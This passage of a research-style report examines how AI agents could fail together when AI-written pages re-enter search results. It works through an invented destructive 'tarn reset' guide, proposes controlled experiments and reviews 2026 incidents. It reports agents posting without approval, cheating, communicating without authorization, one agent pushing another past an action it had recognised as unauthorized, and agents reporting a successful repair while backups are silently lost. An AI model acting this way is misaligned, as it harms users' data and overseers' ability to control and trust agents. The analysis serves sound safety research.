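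Standard accuracy measures may not reveal any of this. Yu and colleagues call their simulated search system "deceptively healthy" because its answers stayed about as accurate while AI pages replaced most of its sources. In the example with 10,000 agents, measuring each agent's error rate gives 1% whether the agents fail separately or all together. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* recommends audits that measure how often models fail at the same time.

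An operator would notice a thousand deleted databases without a special measure, but noticing harm afterward is too late if nobody can undo it. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only prevention, not monitoring, works against irreversible harm. Their proof assumes that no review can intercept the action in time, which is true of an agent with unrestricted access to a server but not of one that has to wait for a competent person's approval.

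Bandara and colleagues see a slower danger in epistemic recursion, the web's drift away from what people know first-hand. Even an agent that checks its sources would then have less to check them against, which would make all the other problems worse. They predict this drift but have not measured it.

### The case for self-limiting noise

Most errors probably stay small because agents work under different conditions. Two agents that read the same page may have different files, permissions and software versions, so a command that deletes data on one server may only produce an error message on another. Users also ask for different things, and a small change in a search query can bring up different pages.

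The agents themselves may vary less than their users, though. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models made much more similar choices than people did when there was no reward for agreeing or disagreeing. When choosing differently from one another was rewarded, people did far better than the models. Thousands of instances that encounter the same error message may therefore run nearly the same search.

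People also keep publishing new text, which Druck and Smith left out of their simulations. If a popular program breaks, its developers and users will often explain the problem within hours, and they know things no model could have guessed. A search engine that prefers well-known sites will tend to put the developers' explanation first. This protection is weaker for less popular subjects, such as the program Tarn, which may have one overworked developer and a forum with few visitors.

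Search systems can also filter out bad pages. A language model did this with deliberately misleading pages in Yu and colleagues' experiment, but a model is less likely to catch mistakes that it would make itself. Yu and colleagues suggest filtering pages before they enter the index, for example by flagging fluent text that names few sources. They did not test this, and it might also flag correct pages, such as a programming tutorial that names few sources.

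Finally, people correct errors that they can see. In March 2026, an engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyze a technical question on an internal forum. The Information reported that the agent posted its answer there without approval. Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and company and user data became visible to staff who were not authorized to see it. The incident lasted less than two hours. According to The Verge's report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and said that nobody had mishandled user data.

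Meta could respond quickly because it controlled both the forum and the data, and the damage was obvious. When a public web page gives advice that seems to work, any damage isn't obvious, and the model's developer doesn't control both the page and the data.

### A guide with a destructive command

Suppose an update to Tarn causes a new error, "index out of date", which stops automatic backups. The correct fix is to run "tarn reindex". A user asks a chatbot about the error, and the model guesses "tarn reset", which clears the error by deleting the index and every backup listed in it. The user publishes the answer as a guide, and a search engine indexes it before Tarn's developer updates the manual.

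The numbers in this example are invented. Each week, 500 coding agents run into the error while working on something else, and 300 of them search for it. Of those, 150 read the guide in their search results, and 60 decide to use its command. Twenty of the 60 don't run it, because the agent reads the command's help text first or a person refuses permission. The other 40 do.

What happens next depends on how soon the damage appears.

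| | The damage appears at once | The damage stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent sees | The project's files are gone and the task fails | The error is gone and the tests pass |
| What the agent reports | A failure | A successful repair |
| New pages in the first week | Four warnings | Four recommendations |
| New recommendations that enter the index | None | Two |

If the command also deletes the project's working files, nobody recommends it, and later agents find the guide alongside several warnings. Forty projects have lost data, but the loop has stopped. If the command deletes only the old backups, the users are satisfied. One posts the repair on a forum, and another has the agent save it in a public project's instruction file, where the next agent receives it as an order. In this case the reproduction number for the first week is 2, so the advice is spreading.

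Both versions are the same until the command runs. The outcome therefore depends on whether the damage becomes visible before anyone writes the repair down. A careful agent could reveal the damage sooner by listing the backups after running the command, or avoid it by trying the command on a copy first.

The spread will slow even if the damage stays hidden, because the new pages compete for the same 300 searches. If the pages eventually reach all of those agents, about 80 a week will run the command. Suppose the first user tries to restore a backup after six weeks and discovers the loss. By then, at most 40 + (5 × 80), or 440, projects will have no backups. The original guide would have caused 240 of these losses without any copies. So in this example most of the harm comes from many agents reading one page, and the loop adds at most 200 cases.

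The loop could add more failures if agents became more willing to run the command after seeing several pages agree. It would also make the cleanup harder. A user who discovers the loss can ask one blogger to correct one guide, but by then a dozen pages with different owners may repeat the command. It would be better for Tarn's developer to release a version that keeps deleted backups for 30 days. Making the command ask for confirmation would probably help less. The package runner in Eriksen's case asks before it installs anything, but Eriksen says that agents and most people simply agree.

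### Telling a shared page from shared weights

Even 440 identical mistakes would not prove that the guide caused them, because the model that guessed "tarn reset" for the first user might make the same guess for many others, with or without a search. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes "monoculture collapse", in which agents with the same model fail on the same inputs because of what they have in common, from "conformity bias", in which agents influence one another.

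Programs that models write tend to fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study in which Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had five coding agents, using 23 models, produce 48 programs from the same specification. Many of the programs shared failures. Researchers can therefore learn little about the retrieval loop from a count of identical errors unless they also know how often the errors occur without the page.

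To measure this, researchers could set up disposable servers with the Tarn error and a private copy of the search results, then assign each task at random to one of four groups. The last column contains invented results for 400 tasks per group.

| What the search returns | Agents that run "tarn reset" |
|---|---|
| The usual pages, without the guide | 3% |
| The usual pages and the model's guide | 12% |
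| The usual pages and a guide by the same model with the right command | 2% |
| The usual pages and a person's guide with the destructive command | 11% |

Shared weights would explain the 3%, since those agents never saw the guide. Adding the guide raises the rate by 9 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of about 5 to 13 points, so three quarters of the mistakes in the second group would be due to the guide. The person's guide does nearly as much harm as the model's, so in this example it would not matter who wrote it. The group with the right command shows whether a correct guide can prevent mistakes that the model would otherwise make.

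This would establish the effect of one page but not of the loop. To test the loop, researchers could create 40 small private webs and let agents work in them for ten rounds. After each round, they would add the agents' reports and guides to the search index in half the webs and discard them in the other half. If failures rose over time only where the agents' writing returned to the index, the loop would be the cause. Researchers would need many separate webs because chance has a large effect on which pages survive, as it did on which Twitch streamers survived in Druck and Smith's repeated runs.

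Druck and Smith used a control like this to study the variety of answers, but nobody seems to have used one to study harmful actions. A search company could also run a version of the first test on real traffic by hiding a suspect page from a random half of the searches that would return it. It could do this ethically only with pages it had good reason to hide from everyone, so the test would have to be short.

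### What the 2026 incident reports name as causes

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names text by other instances as a cause of the July 2026 attack. It lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among four patterns behind the attack, along with cheating, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks and unauthorized communication. In one case, an agent paused because it recognized that an action was unauthorized, and another agent told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline.

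The same report also gives causes that the agents shared before they read anything. OpenAI believes the unauthorized communication grew out of training in which agents learned to work in teams. The agents also faced the same difficulty, since 93% of the tasks they discussed on the message board came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

In the incident, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and only about 1,200 used the board, but comparing the two groups can't replace the experiment with and without the page, because chance did not decide which agents found the board. METR reports that they were usually the ones with impossible tasks, which had started looking for ways to cheat. METR's transcripts also came only from agents that had interacted with the board, so they don't cover the others. The timing is better evidence that the messages mattered. On July 11, after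 one agent confirmed on the board that a method of attack worked, hundreds of agents left other projects to join in. Shared weights alone would not explain why they all changed course then.

These were messages that agents wrote for one another, not pages that a search returned during ordinary work. The posts on DseWiki were closer to the retrieval loop because they were on a public website, but they were also meant for other agents. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers have found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites. Most of these finds consist of a few posts, and many lack independent confirmation.

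Two incidents at large companies each contain part of the loop. At Meta, a model wrote the bad advice, but a person read it and acted on it. Amazon says that one of its outages in early 2026 involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company doesn't say who wrote the wiki. It blames its own systems for letting the engineer's error have too wide an effect, and it disputes that AI played a larger part. Fortune (2026) relays a Financial Times report that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the staff meeting to discuss it.

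There seems to be no published account of an agent causing harm because a web search returned a page written by another instance of its model. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because public incident reports generally leave out an agent's reasoning and browsing history, the records that would identify such a page, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes. The largest collections of incidents may also exclude such cases. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, but only ones in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions, which would leave out an agent that deleted backups because it trusted a bad guide.
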